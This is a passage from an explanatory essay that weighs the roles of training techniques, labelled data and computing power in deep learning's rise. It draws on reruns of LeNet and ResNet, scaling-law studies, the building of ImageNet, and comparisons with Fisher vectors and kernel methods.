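Data: ½[(82 − 54) + (32 − 24)] = ½(28 + 8) = 18

The two shares add up to the total reduction of 58 errors, from 82 to 24, so the techniques account for 69 per cent of it and the data for 31 per cent.

The techniques alone remove 50 errors and the extra data alone removes 28. The total of 78 is 20 more than they remove together. Either one would have removed those 20 errors, and the Shapley value divides them equally. So the techniques and the extra data were partly substitutes on this task, which makes sense because shifted images, dropout and additional digits all reduce overfitting.

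The split also depends on whether augmentation, here shifting the images, counts as data. Augmentation removed 29 of the 50 errors that the techniques removed from the small dataset. If the same proportion of the 40 errors credited to the techniques is reassigned to data, data accounts for about 41 errors and the techniques for about 17, which reverses the conclusion. These figures are approximate because Karpathy reported no run with augmentation alone. An exact division among five causes (loss function, optimiser, augmentation, dropout with rectified units, and extra data) would need all 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A laptop could run them in hours, but the 1989 workstation would have needed more than three months in total for even the shortest version of each.

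### Why the figures may not apply to 1989

The real postcode digits were messier than Karpathy's substitutes. In a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, the 1989 group tested a smaller network on the same 2,007 handwritten digits plus 700 printed ones. It misclassified 3.4 per cent, or about 92. The group attributed about half of these errors to software that had cut the digits out badly and another quarter to wrong labels, which would leave only about 23 for a better network to correct. Karpathy's digits must have had far fewer such faults, since his best network made only 24 errors in total. Modern techniques would probably have achieved less on the original images.

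Karpathy also knew what to try, because 33 years of research had already separated techniques that work, such as dropout and AdamW, from many that failed. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find the good ones through trials that each took three to ten days.

A small network is also a poor test of some ideas. Karpathy points out that many later inventions mainly stabilize the training of much larger networks, so they could not have shown their value here. Vision transformers do very well at large scale, but when he tried a tiny one with about as many weights and operations as the 1989 network, it did worse. He had run out of easy improvements by the time he reached 32 errors, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

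### New training for ResNet-50

Later reruns used networks large enough to recognise photographs, and most of them concerned the newer competition between vision transformers and ResNets. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches should exchange information. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the design and reported that it needed between a quarter and half as much training compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. ResNets are convolutional networks from 2015 in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so that *y* = *x* + *F*(*x*). The *x* term gives the error signal a direct path back through the network, making it possible to train 50 or even 200 layers.

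In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou kept the standard 50-layer network, ResNet-50, and changed only how they trained it. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1 to 80.4 per cent. The new recipe used a different optimiser and loss function, stronger data augmentation that blends pairs of images, and 600 passes through the training data instead of 90.

The shortest new recipe separates the effect of better methods from that of longer training. It makes 100 passes over images 160 pixels square, where the old recipe made 90 passes at 224 pixels. Since the arithmetic in a convolutional network grows with the number of pixels, this equals 100 × (160/224)² ≈ 51 full-size passes, a little over half the old amount. Accuracy still rose to 78.1 per cent. The first two points of improvement therefore came from better methods with less compute, and the other 2.3 points took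 about 12 times as much arithmetic as the short recipe. These gains are too large to be due to chance, because accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points (one standard deviation) over 100 runs with different random seeds.

Wightman and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. The published score for DeiT-S was 79.8 per cent, 3.7 points above the old score for ResNet-50. They then tuned a recipe for each network, allowing 300 passes in both cases:

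| ImageNet accuracy | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network was more accurate than the other when both were trained with its own recipe. When each used its best recipe, the transformer led by 0.5 points, so most of its apparent advantage had come from better training. On a second set of test images, the transformer led with either recipe, though by only 0.2 points with ResNet-50's.

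The order of changes matters in large networks too. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) improved a 200-layer ResNet one change at a time. Better training raised its accuracy from 79.0 to 82.2 per cent, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4, so they credit training with three quarters of the gain. But increasing the number of passes through the training data from 90 to 350 lowered accuracy by half a point at first, and helped only after they had added techniques against overfitting. Reducing the penalty on large weights late in the sequence added 1.5 points, but the same change lowered a 200-layer network's accuracy by 0.8 points without those techniques.

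### ConvNeXt

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) also changed the architecture. Their target was Swin-T, a vision transformer that scored 81.3 per cent with about the same arithmetic per image as ResNet-50. A modern training recipe alone raised ResNet-50's score from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent, closing about half the gap. They then borrowed design choices from transformers one at a time, including wider convolution windows and fewer activation functions, while keeping the amount of arithmetic roughly constant. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0 per cent without a transformer's attention mechanism.

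It is again uncertain how much of the gain came from training and how much from design. Wightman and colleagues had already trained an unchanged ResNet-50 to 79.8 per cent in the same 300 passes, a point higher than in this experiment. If their training recipe would not also have improved ConvNeXt, the new design added about 2.2 points rather than 3.2.

Liu and colleagues say that none of their design choices was new. Other researchers had studied each one over the previous decade, but nobody had combined them all. The team in effect learned from transformers which old ideas to combine. Rectified units and good starting weights had a similar history.

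### Much more data for old and plain designs

Other reruns kept the design and increased the data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) used NFNet, a convolutional network from about the same time as the first vision transformers. They kept its architecture and training procedure, adjusting only simple settings such as the step size. They trained it first on about 4 billion labelled images and then on ImageNet. Its accuracy rose to 90.4 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best NFNet without extra data.

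Pretraining NFNet took about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. Smith and colleagues estimated that one vision transformer needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips to reach 90.2 per cent accuracy, and that a larger one needed 280,000 to reach 90.45. At this scale, transformers no longer had their supposed advantage, although NFNet's design was optimised for those chips. Smith and colleagues point out that many earlier studies had compared transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet.

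"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" concludes that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, which a footnote defines as one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients. Many deep networks before 2010 did not have stable gradients, so the result does not show that compute and data would have been enough for them.

A harder test is a network without convolution, like the ones the Swiss group had trained on digits. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained such networks on photographs, shrinking large images to 64 pixels square:

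| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 100 passes | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| With augmentation, 5,000 passes | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Larger network, pretrained on 12 million labelled images | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaging 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 51.5% |
| Small ResNet, no pretraining | 93.2% | 69.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the additional data and training closed the whole gap to a small convolutional network. On ImageNet, they closed about 70 per cent of the gap to a ResNet that had no pretraining but had the advantage of full-size images. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that plain networks have trouble with objects away from the centre of the picture. That would explain why averaging many crops helped so much on ImageNet, and would fit the success of plain networks on MNIST, where the digits are centred.

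These networks needed a lot of data to make up for their lack of convolution. The best use of a compute budget *C* was to let the number of weights grow as *C*^0.35 and the number of examples as *C*^0.65. Ten times the compute should go into about 2.2 times as many weights and 4.5 times as many images, whereas transformers do best when the two grow equally. Even 12 million images could not replace augmentation. A smaller network pretrained on them without augmentation reached 69.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a network trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with augmentation, reached 75.4 per cent.

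At the speed Bachmann and colleagues report, pretraining the larger network took only about 100 hours on a single graphics card. But the network differed from 1980s designs in using rectified units, skip connections like those in a ResNet, and layer normalisation, a method from 2016 that rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size. Bachmann and colleagues found that even their simplest network needed layer normalisation to train reliably at every size.

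### Reruns in 2026

Recent studies still find that training and data explain much of what looks like an effect of architecture. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) tested whether a reported advantage of convolutional networks on microscope images remains when pretraining is matched, and reached the conclusion in its title. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) tested whether training alone could lead a small vision transformer to focus on nearby parts of an image, as convolutional networks do by design. It kept the architecture fixed and changed only the augmentation and the label smoothing, which makes the target answers slightly less certain.

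*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared how well networks' internal features predict finger measurements from photographs of hands. With matched pretraining, a ConvNeXt explained 40.5 per cent of the variation and a vision transformer 37.9 per cent. Pretraining the ConvNeXt on a larger version of ImageNet raised its figure to 45.5 per cent, so the extra data made about twice as much difference as the architecture. Networks trained with other objectives, most of which did not use category labels, reached about 55 per cent. A change of objective counts as a new idea, so these results do not show that data matters more than ideas in general.

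The strongest warning about such comparisons is that the "before" figure can be misleading unless the old method is rerun. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compared results from new step sizes with accuracies stored with older models, then retrained the older models to check. One apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9 points, and on average only about a fifth of a measured gain remained. Karpathy avoided this mistake by rerunning the 1989 methods himself. If he had started from the published 102 errors, his total improvement would have looked like 78 errors instead of 58.

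### What a rerun can show about causes

Rerunning an old network with better training methods can show that its architecture was not the obstacle. ResNet-50 and the 1989 digit reader could both perform much better than their first users knew. But a rerun cannot show how long it would have taken to find those methods without fast computers. If researchers found them only because they could run thousands of trials, part of the improvement credited to techniques is due to hardware.

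These experiments don't fully test what the imagined 1989 laboratory could have done with the resources of 2012. Karpathy's run with 50,000 digits and the old methods comes closest. It eliminated 28 errors, about half of the full improvement of 58. But he kept the network at its original size, so the run is little evidence of what a much larger one could have done. Bachmann and colleagues did enlarge a plain network, but they trained it with methods that the 1989 laboratory did not have. A direct test would be to train an enlarged LeNet-5 on ImageNet with squared error, tanh units and the starting weights of the 1990s, and then add the later ideas in different orders.

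## What more labelled data did on its own

The effect of more data is hard to test separately from the effect of more computing power. A program that trains on ten times as many examples does ten times as much arithmetic in each pass, and often needs a larger network to benefit. Karpathy's rerun with extra digits took far more arithmetic even though the network stayed the same size. Several studies have still varied the amount of data systematically, and some report enough detail to estimate how much of the gain needed extra computation.

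### A thousand times as much text

In the best-known early test, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained programs to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label the examples by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right word, which can be hidden and used to check the program's guess. Earlier studies had used less than a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion, trained four simple learning methods on larger and larger portions, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. None of the methods was a deep network, though one was a perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of weights.

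All four methods kept improving up to the full billion words, and each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, found that the worst of five methods did better when trained on about 20 million words than the best did when trained on one million. A program that counted which word had appeared between the same two neighbours was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion. Researchers who compare methods fairly on a small dataset can therefore choose one that will be outperformed on a large one.

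Learning curves can also stop too early. Banko and Brill's first curve, which went up to a million words, seemed to be levelling off. Yet when they examined a sample of one method's remaining errors at a billion words, they judged that more text could correct 57 per cent of them. Another 42 per cent depended on information the program did not use, such as the meaning of the whole sentence, so no amount of text would have helped.

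The extra text needed correct labels. In one experiment, ten programs learned from a million labelled words, then labelled more text themselves, keeping only the labels on which all ten agreed. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent with 100 million words of the extra text, but fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, accuracy was 98.8 per cent.

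### The shape of the curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the effect of data on deep networks, using about 50 years of GPU time. They repeatedly doubled the amount of training data and searched for the best network at each size. The results fitted a power law, to which theory adds a floor:

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *a* sets the height of the curve, *b* sets its steepness, and *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because some labels are wrong. If *b* is 0.309, the value for ImageNet, and we use invented values of 1,400 for *a* and 5 per cent for *c*, the error is about 45 per cent with 100,000 images, 25 per cent with a million, 15 per cent with ten million and 10 per cent with 100 million. Each tenfold increase in images lowers the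 error by about half as many percentage points as the one before.

The steepness varied widely between tasks. The last two columns follow from *b* and apply to the part of the error above the floor.

| Task | *b* | Reduction from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first guess | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
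| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

Theory for simple models predicts a *b* of 0.5 or 1, much steeper than any of these. However, *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) later presented a toy model that can produce any positive *b*.

Better methods lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of language network had the same steepness, *b*, and a newer optimiser cut the error of a network that predicted letters by about 5 per cent at every size. With a *b* of about 0.095, achieving the same improvement through data alone would have required 1.7 times as much text. Banko and Brill, however, found that the ranking of methods changed as data grew, which could not happen if every method had the same steepness. The results probably differ because Hestness and colleagues compared deep networks with one another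 and retuned them for each amount of data, while Banko and Brill compared very different programs.

The power law breaks down when data is scarce. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet networks did little better than guessing. Researchers commonly used 15 to 30 training images per category with Caltech 101, a standard dataset of the 2000s (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A deep network trained only on that many images would probably have performed poorly, however fast the computer. But Hestness and colleagues also found that networks with badly chosen starting weights or optimiser settings could get stuck at the level of guessing even with plenty of data. A researcher who saw only the error rate could therefore easily blame a shortage of data when the network needed a new idea, such as a better way to choose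 starting weights.

Given enough data, a network of fixed size runs out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million weights at about 860 hours. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) also treats error as depending jointly on the amount of data and the size of the network. The long, steady curves that Hestness and colleagues report therefore reflect larger networks as well as more data. On ImageNet, the number of weights in the best network grew as *n*^0.573, where *n* is the number of images, so ten times as many images needed 3.7 times as many weights. If the arithmetic per image grows in proportion to the weights, each pass through the larger dataset took 37 times as much arithmetic.

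### Three hundred million images

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained the same 101-layer ResNet design on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images from an internal Google collection, then trained each resulting network further on standard tasks. Software had labelled the images, and about 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Performance again rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data roughly tripled. The full collection raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent and the score on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. Larger networks gained more, about 3 points on COCO with 152 layers compared with 1.9 with 50.

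These gains are modest given that the dataset has about 250 times as many images as ImageNet's 1.2 million, and some of them came from longer training. On a COCO validation set, the network scored 35.0 after 1.3 passes through the 300 million images and 36.8 after four. It had trained on every image by the first measurement, so the last 1.8 points came from further computation.

Their figures also allow a rough comparison with computation held nearly constant. A network trained with four passes through 30 million of the Google images processed about 120 million images, counting repeats, and scored 31.9. A network trained on ImageNet alone processed about 160 million and scored 34.5. The first network was trained on 25 times as many distinct images but did worse, perhaps because ImageNet's labels were cleaner and its training settings better tuned. Sun and colleagues say they had too little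 time to tune the larger runs, which took two months on 50 GPUs, so they probably underestimated the value of data. They had also trained the ImageNet network until it stopped improving, so more computation without more images would have gained little.

### How ImageNet was built

Before ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li had made Caltech 101, a dataset of 9,000 images, and had seen that vision programs did better with larger and more varied datasets. Understanding AI reports that her ambition for ImageNet came from an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "husky" comes under "working dog" and "dog".

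The team found candidate pictures with image search engines, and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more variety. Only about one search result in ten was correct, so people had to check more than 10,000 candidates per category. In their slides *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) estimate that this would take one person 19 years of nonstop work, assuming 40,000 categories and three checks of each picture at two pictures a second. The team considered letting software choose the pictures, but decided that a dataset made by machines could only be as good as the best algorithms of its time. Instead, 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries did the checking.

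These workers made mistakes and disagreed. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that set how many votes each category needed, since confirming a Burmese cat took more people than confirming a cat. The program first collected at least ten votes on each image in a sample from the category and calculated how reliable each pattern of votes was. It then gathered votes on the other images until the result was reliable enough. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7 per cent of the images were correctly labelled. The figure was at most a quarter for TinyImages, a 2008 collection of 80 million thumbnails.

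Many colleagues thought ImageNet was a mistake. A mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far", and people doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many images. A 2009 conference accepted the ImageNet paper only as a poster.

### The contests before neural networks

For two years, the results seemed to support the doubters. Russakovsky and colleagues report that support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 with top-5 errors of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was "too much for most algorithms to handle". In 2012, when AlexNet won, the best entry without a neural network did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

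ImageNet alone did not produce the breakthrough. Eleven teams had the same training images in 2010, and their error rates ranged from 28.2 to 78.7 per cent. Li and Deng report that the winning error rate fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2016, even though most researchers continued to use about a million ImageNet images. Comparisons between years are approximate because the organisers replaced some categories each year.

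Older object detectors give more direct evidence that some methods cannot use extra data. The main detection contest before ImageNet was PASCAL. For *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues collected about ten times as many training images as PASCAL had provided for 11 kinds of object. They trained detectors that match templates to the edges in an image. Performance levelled off at about ten templates per object and 100 examples per template, and standard software sometimes got worse with more data until they retuned it. Detectors whose templates shared parts did better with the same edge measurements. The researchers therefore expected the largest gains to come from better representations and learning algorithms.

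Some methods other than neural networks could also use more data. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015), a standard part-based detector improved by only 1 per cent when its training set of cars tripled, but another detector built from support vector machines kept improving. For comparison, *Fast R-CNN* (2015) reports that roughly tripling the number of training images raised a neural detector's score from 66.9 to 70.0 per cent.

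### Counting the years

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that datasets may have held back AI more than algorithms did. He compared how many years old each was at the time of six well-known advances:

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
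| IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's object recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The gap depends heavily on how he chose the dates. He usually dated an algorithm by its oldest ancestor, saying the successful program used "a variant" of it, but he dated Watson's documents by their latest update. GoogLeNet counts as a 25-year-old convolutional network even though its design was new in 2014. If we date the design to 2014 and the data by its ancestors, the algorithm's age falls to zero and the dataset's rises to 18 years, since Li and Deng's list of earlier image collections goes back to 1996. All six algorithms in his table date from 1983 to 1992, so their ages mostly reflect how late each advance came.

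Wissner-Gross also included only successes, so large datasets that led to no comparable advance, such as TinyImages, could not count against his hypothesis. His choice of dataset for Deep Blue is doubtful too, because the program depended on fast search and hand-built rules at least as much as on its library of grandmaster games. The Atari "dataset" is a collection of games in which a program generates its own experience, which takes computing power.

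Even if the dates were exact, a short delay would not prove that data was the obstacle. Researchers often collect a dataset because they expect to be able to use it soon, as Google probably did when it gathered its translation text in the same year as its result. The table also omits hardware. The graphics cards used to train AlexNet were even newer than ImageNet, so by the same reasoning they would be the limiting factor.

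### "Only new datasets"

The AI researcher Jack Morris made a bolder version of the argument in 2025. His blog post, reprinted by Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, matches each of four breakthroughs with a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, and transformers (the network design behind modern language models) from the text of the web. Chatbots then learned from people's judgements of good answers, and reasoning models from programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers. Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that without AlexNet or transformers, researchers might have found other networks to learn from the same data.

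Morris's best evidence is an attempt to replace the transformer in a language model. After about a year of work and hundreds of changes, researchers got a different architecture to perform about as well on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that each dataset limits how well any method can perform. He expects the next breakthrough to come from a new source of data, perhaps video or robots.

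Such a ceiling is plausible, since the floor *c* in the learning curve is one. But the example shows only that two heavily refined modern designs performed similarly, not that a 1990s design would have matched them. The year of changes suggests that the details mattered. In the ImageNet contest, error fell by a factor of about nine while the amount of training data hardly changed, which shows how far below the ceiling a design can be. Faster hardware also contributed to that drop, so it is stronger evidence against "only data" than for "only ideas".

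Morris also writes that AlexNet and transformers "unlocked" their data, which concedes much of the case for new methods. Other programs had access to ImageNet in 2010 and to web text well before 2017. If nobody can make full use of a dataset without a new method, the data and the method both deserve credit. His argument is stronger as advice, because researchers who study only methods may overlook an easy improvement. Banko and Brill had drawn the same lesson from their word experiments in 2001.

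### Whether a dataset is an idea

Building ImageNet took several ideas, including the use of WordNet and the system of votes, but it was not an algorithmic innovation in the usual sense, since it did not improve results with the data held fixed. Li and Deng describe the central idea as shifting the focus of visual recognition "from modeling" to data. Li and Krishna, in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022), credit much of the field's progress to researchers who pursued critical problems, which they call north stars, and present ImageNet as a result of that approach.

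Li and Deng, who helped build ImageNet, list the return of neural networks among the project's unexpected outcomes. They also say that relatively few researchers used its carefully built hierarchy of categories. The size and accuracy of the collection turned out to matter more than its structure.

The distinction matters for forecasting because the supply of labels does not follow hardware prices. Cheap online labour and image search made ImageNet affordable, but someone still had to decide it was worth making. Banko and Brill estimated in 2001 that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. They calculated that people could correct the errors for $2 million if software could pick out exactly the words an automatic tagger had got wrong.

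## Other old methods given the same data and computing power

If more compute and data were enough to cause the revival, they should have revived other old methods too. Every team in the ImageNet contest had the same labelled images, and any of them could have bought graphics cards, so the results of the rival methods help separate the effect of scale from that of using a neural network.

### Fisher vectors on ImageNet

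The strongest rivals used Fisher vectors, a way of turning an image into a long list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, explain how the method works. The program takes many small patches from an image, about 1,000 in some experiments, and describes each with 64 numbers, using a hand-designed formula. It compares these patches with a Gaussian mixture of perhaps 256 clusters, fitted beforehand to patches from many images. For each cluster *k*, it calculates how far the image's patches lie from the cluster's centre on average:

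*G*ₖ = (1/(*T*√*w*ₖ)) Σₜ γₜ(*k*)(*x*ₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

Here *x*ₜ is the description of patch *t*, *T* is the number of patches, and γₜ(*k*) is the probability that the patch belongs to cluster *k*. The cluster has centre μₖ, spread σₖ and a share *w*ₖ of all patches. A similar formula compares the spreads. With 64 numbers per patch and 256 clusters, the two formulas give 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 numbers, and repeating the process for colour doubles this to 65,536. A linear support vector machine for each category then learns one weight for each number, which is the only step that uses the labels.

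These systems were large. With 1,000 categories, a system using 65,536 numbers per image needed about 66 million weights, slightly more than AlexNet had. The largest version used about a million numbers per image and therefore needed a billion weights. Its final step took about a billion multiplications per image, close to AlexNet's total of 1.4 billion operations.

The ImageNet results for 2012 include several versions of the same systems:

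| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, contest images only | 16.4% |
| University of Tokyo, Fisher vectors plus other features | 26.2% |
| University of Tokyo, Fisher vectors only | 26.6% |
| Oxford, Fisher vectors plus further classifiers | 27.0% |
| Oxford, Fisher vectors only | 27.3% |
| Xerox and INRIA, about a million numbers per image | 27.1% |
| Xerox and INRIA, about 64,000 numbers per image | 33.4% |

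Making the vectors 16 times as long helped Xerox and INRIA a lot. But the best entries from the three groups were within a point of one another, and additional components reduced the error by less than half a point. A separate ImageNet analysis found that AlexNet beat the Tokyo system on nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

Fisher vectors could make use of more data. Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, trained classifiers for 18 kinds of object on photographs from the website Flickr. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking the right images first:

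| Numbers per image | 1,800 training images | 926,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 35.1 | 44.5 |
| 32,768 | 39.9 | 55.7 |

Longer vectors added 4.8 points with little data and 11.2 points with a lot, so vector length and data reinforced each other, much as network size and data do. Longer training helped less, with about ten times as many steps raising ImageNet accuracy by only one or two points.

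The long vectors also took up a lot of space. At two megabytes per image, the full dataset of the 2010 contest would have filled about 2.8 terabytes, and Sánchez and Perronnin warned that a computer could spend more time reading the data than calculating with it. To solve this, their program compressed each vector by dividing it into groups of numbers and replacing each group with the nearest of 256 standard groups. With eight numbers per group, for example, this reduced 32 bytes to one. In a later test on shorter vectors, Sánchez and colleagues found that compression lowered accuracy by about two points.

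The methods that competed with deep learning also had new ideas. Researchers proposed the Fisher kernel, the basis of Fisher vectors, in 1998, but applied it to images only in 2007 and added important corrections in 2010. According to ImageNet, a Fisher-vector system from Xerox had an error of 33.6 per cent in its 2010 contest, and the Xerox team won the next year with 25.8 per cent. This makes it harder to argue that the older methods lost because nobody was improving them.

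The comparison with AlexNet was still not quite equal. Sánchez and colleagues note that AlexNet was trained with random crops and lighting changes, which they did not use. AlexNet also trained for about a week on two graphics cards, while each Fisher-vector classifier skipped most of the images outside its category. But ten times as many steps had helped so little that an equal amount of training would probably not have closed the ten-point gap.

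### Kernel methods for speech and images

The support vector machines of the 1990s could also use a nonlinear similarity measure, or kernel. Training the standard version requires a table, called the kernel matrix, of the similarity between every pair of examples. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, the matrix would have 1.44 trillion entries and take up about 5.8 terabytes at four bytes each. Its size grows with the square of the number of examples, so a computer with 100 times as much memory can hold the matrix for only ten times as many examples. The arithmetic in one pass of neural network training grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Faster computers therefore helped neural networks more than they helped kernel methods that used the full matrix.

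There were ways to avoid storing the whole matrix. Lu, May and colleagues (2014), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, list earlier programs that had handled between 2 million and 50 million examples, although nobody had compared them directly with deep networks. Lu and colleagues used a shortcut that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had published in 2007. It approximates the similarity of two examples *x* and *y* as

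*K*(*x*, *y*) ≈ (1/*D*) Σᵢ √2 cos(ωᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ) × √2 cos(ωᵢ·*y* + *b*ᵢ),

where the weights ωᵢ and shifts *b*ᵢ are random. The program can then turn each example into a list of *D* cosines and train a linear classifier on the lists, without comparing any pairs. The result is equivalent to a neural network with one very wide hidden layer whose weights stay random. Training changes only the weights above that layer.

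Huang and colleagues tried this approach on TIMIT, the small speech collection, in 2014. They got 21.3 per cent of the speech sounds wrong, compared with 20.5 per cent for a deep network. Lu and colleagues tested larger problems. Their table gives the best test error of each method:

| Task | Kernel method | Fully connected deep network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with 6.75 million original and distorted digits | 0.85% | 0.69% |
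| CIFAR-10 photographs | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Bengali telephone speech, words | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| Cantonese telephone speech, characters | 65.7% | 66.3% |

The kernel method was also practical. On one graphics card, a pass through the Bengali data took 15 minutes for the kernel method with 25,000 random units and 28 minutes for a competitive deep network. The kernel method needed up to twice as many passes, but it didn't need the network's additional 12 hours of pretraining. It also had far fewer settings to tune.

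The result on photographs is less impressive than it looks, because Lu and colleagues left out convolutional networks. They said these networks had the advantage of being designed for object recognition, and acknowledged that they do much better on CIFAR-10. The Swiss group's convolutional network had reached an error of 19.5 per cent in 2011. The kernel method, with 4 million random units, made more than twice as many errors.

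In speech recognition, the match was closer, but it took several more years to establish. *A Comparison Between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models* (2016) found that kernels classified individual frames of sound as well as networks did, but that networks could be significantly better at recognising words. The networks' more confident predictions seemed to help the rest of the recogniser. In *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (2017), May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues then used a better rule for when to stop training, put a narrow learned layer above the random units, and selected the units in 50 rounds, keeping those with the most useful learned weights and replacing the rest with new random ones.

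With these changes, the kernel method performed about as well as deep networks. In the 2019 journal version, its test errors on four speech collections ranged from 0.5 points lower than those of the networks to 0.1 points higher. The largest collection had 16 million training frames, for which an exact kernel matrix would have needed about 1,000 terabytes. The networks had four hidden layers of up to 4,000 units each, while the kernel method used a single layer of 100,000 to 400,000 units.

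Kernel methods therefore did revive in speech recognition when researchers gave them graphics cards, millions of examples and a shortcut from 2007. They matched the kind of fully connected network that had convinced speech researchers in 2011, which counts against the view that depth was essential there. The kernel method may have needed some learning below its output layer, though, because choosing among random units is a crude way of learning what they should respond to. On the Cantonese development data, the three changes reduced the best kernel error from 68.6 to 66.7 per cent. The network could use only two of them, and its error fell from 67.7 to 67.1 per cent.

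### Counting words and splitting tables

Some other old methods could also handle large datasets. An n-gram language model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same few words before. In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google used up to 2 trillion words of text to build such models for translation. As the amount of text grew, a crude counting formula they called "stupid backoff" came to perform nearly as well as a much more refined one. This fits what Banko and Brill had found about comparing methods on small datasets.

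But counting makes poor use of additional text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ different five-word sequences, and 2 trillion words of text can contain at most one in 50 million of them. Most possible sequences are nonsense, but many sensible ones will be missing too. A program that only counts also learns nothing about "the dog slept" from seeing "the cat slept". *Infini-gram* (2024) extended the method to 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for the longest earlier match to the preceding text, however long. It predicted the next token correctly 47 per cent of the time, and combining it with neural language models improved their predictions. Even at that size, it was more useful as a supplement to neural networks than as a replacement.

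Decision trees remained competitive much longer on data in tables, such as customer or hospital records. A tree applies a series of tests to the columns, such as whether a patient is over 60, and modern programs add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022 that trees still beat neural networks on tables with about 10,000 rows. A network has less to gain from learning its own features on tables, because a column such as age is already a meaningful measurement, whereas a single pixel means very little. In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a neural network called TabPFN did better than trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. They had pretrained it on millions of artificial tables, so its success required a new training procedure as well as computing power.

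### The hardware lottery

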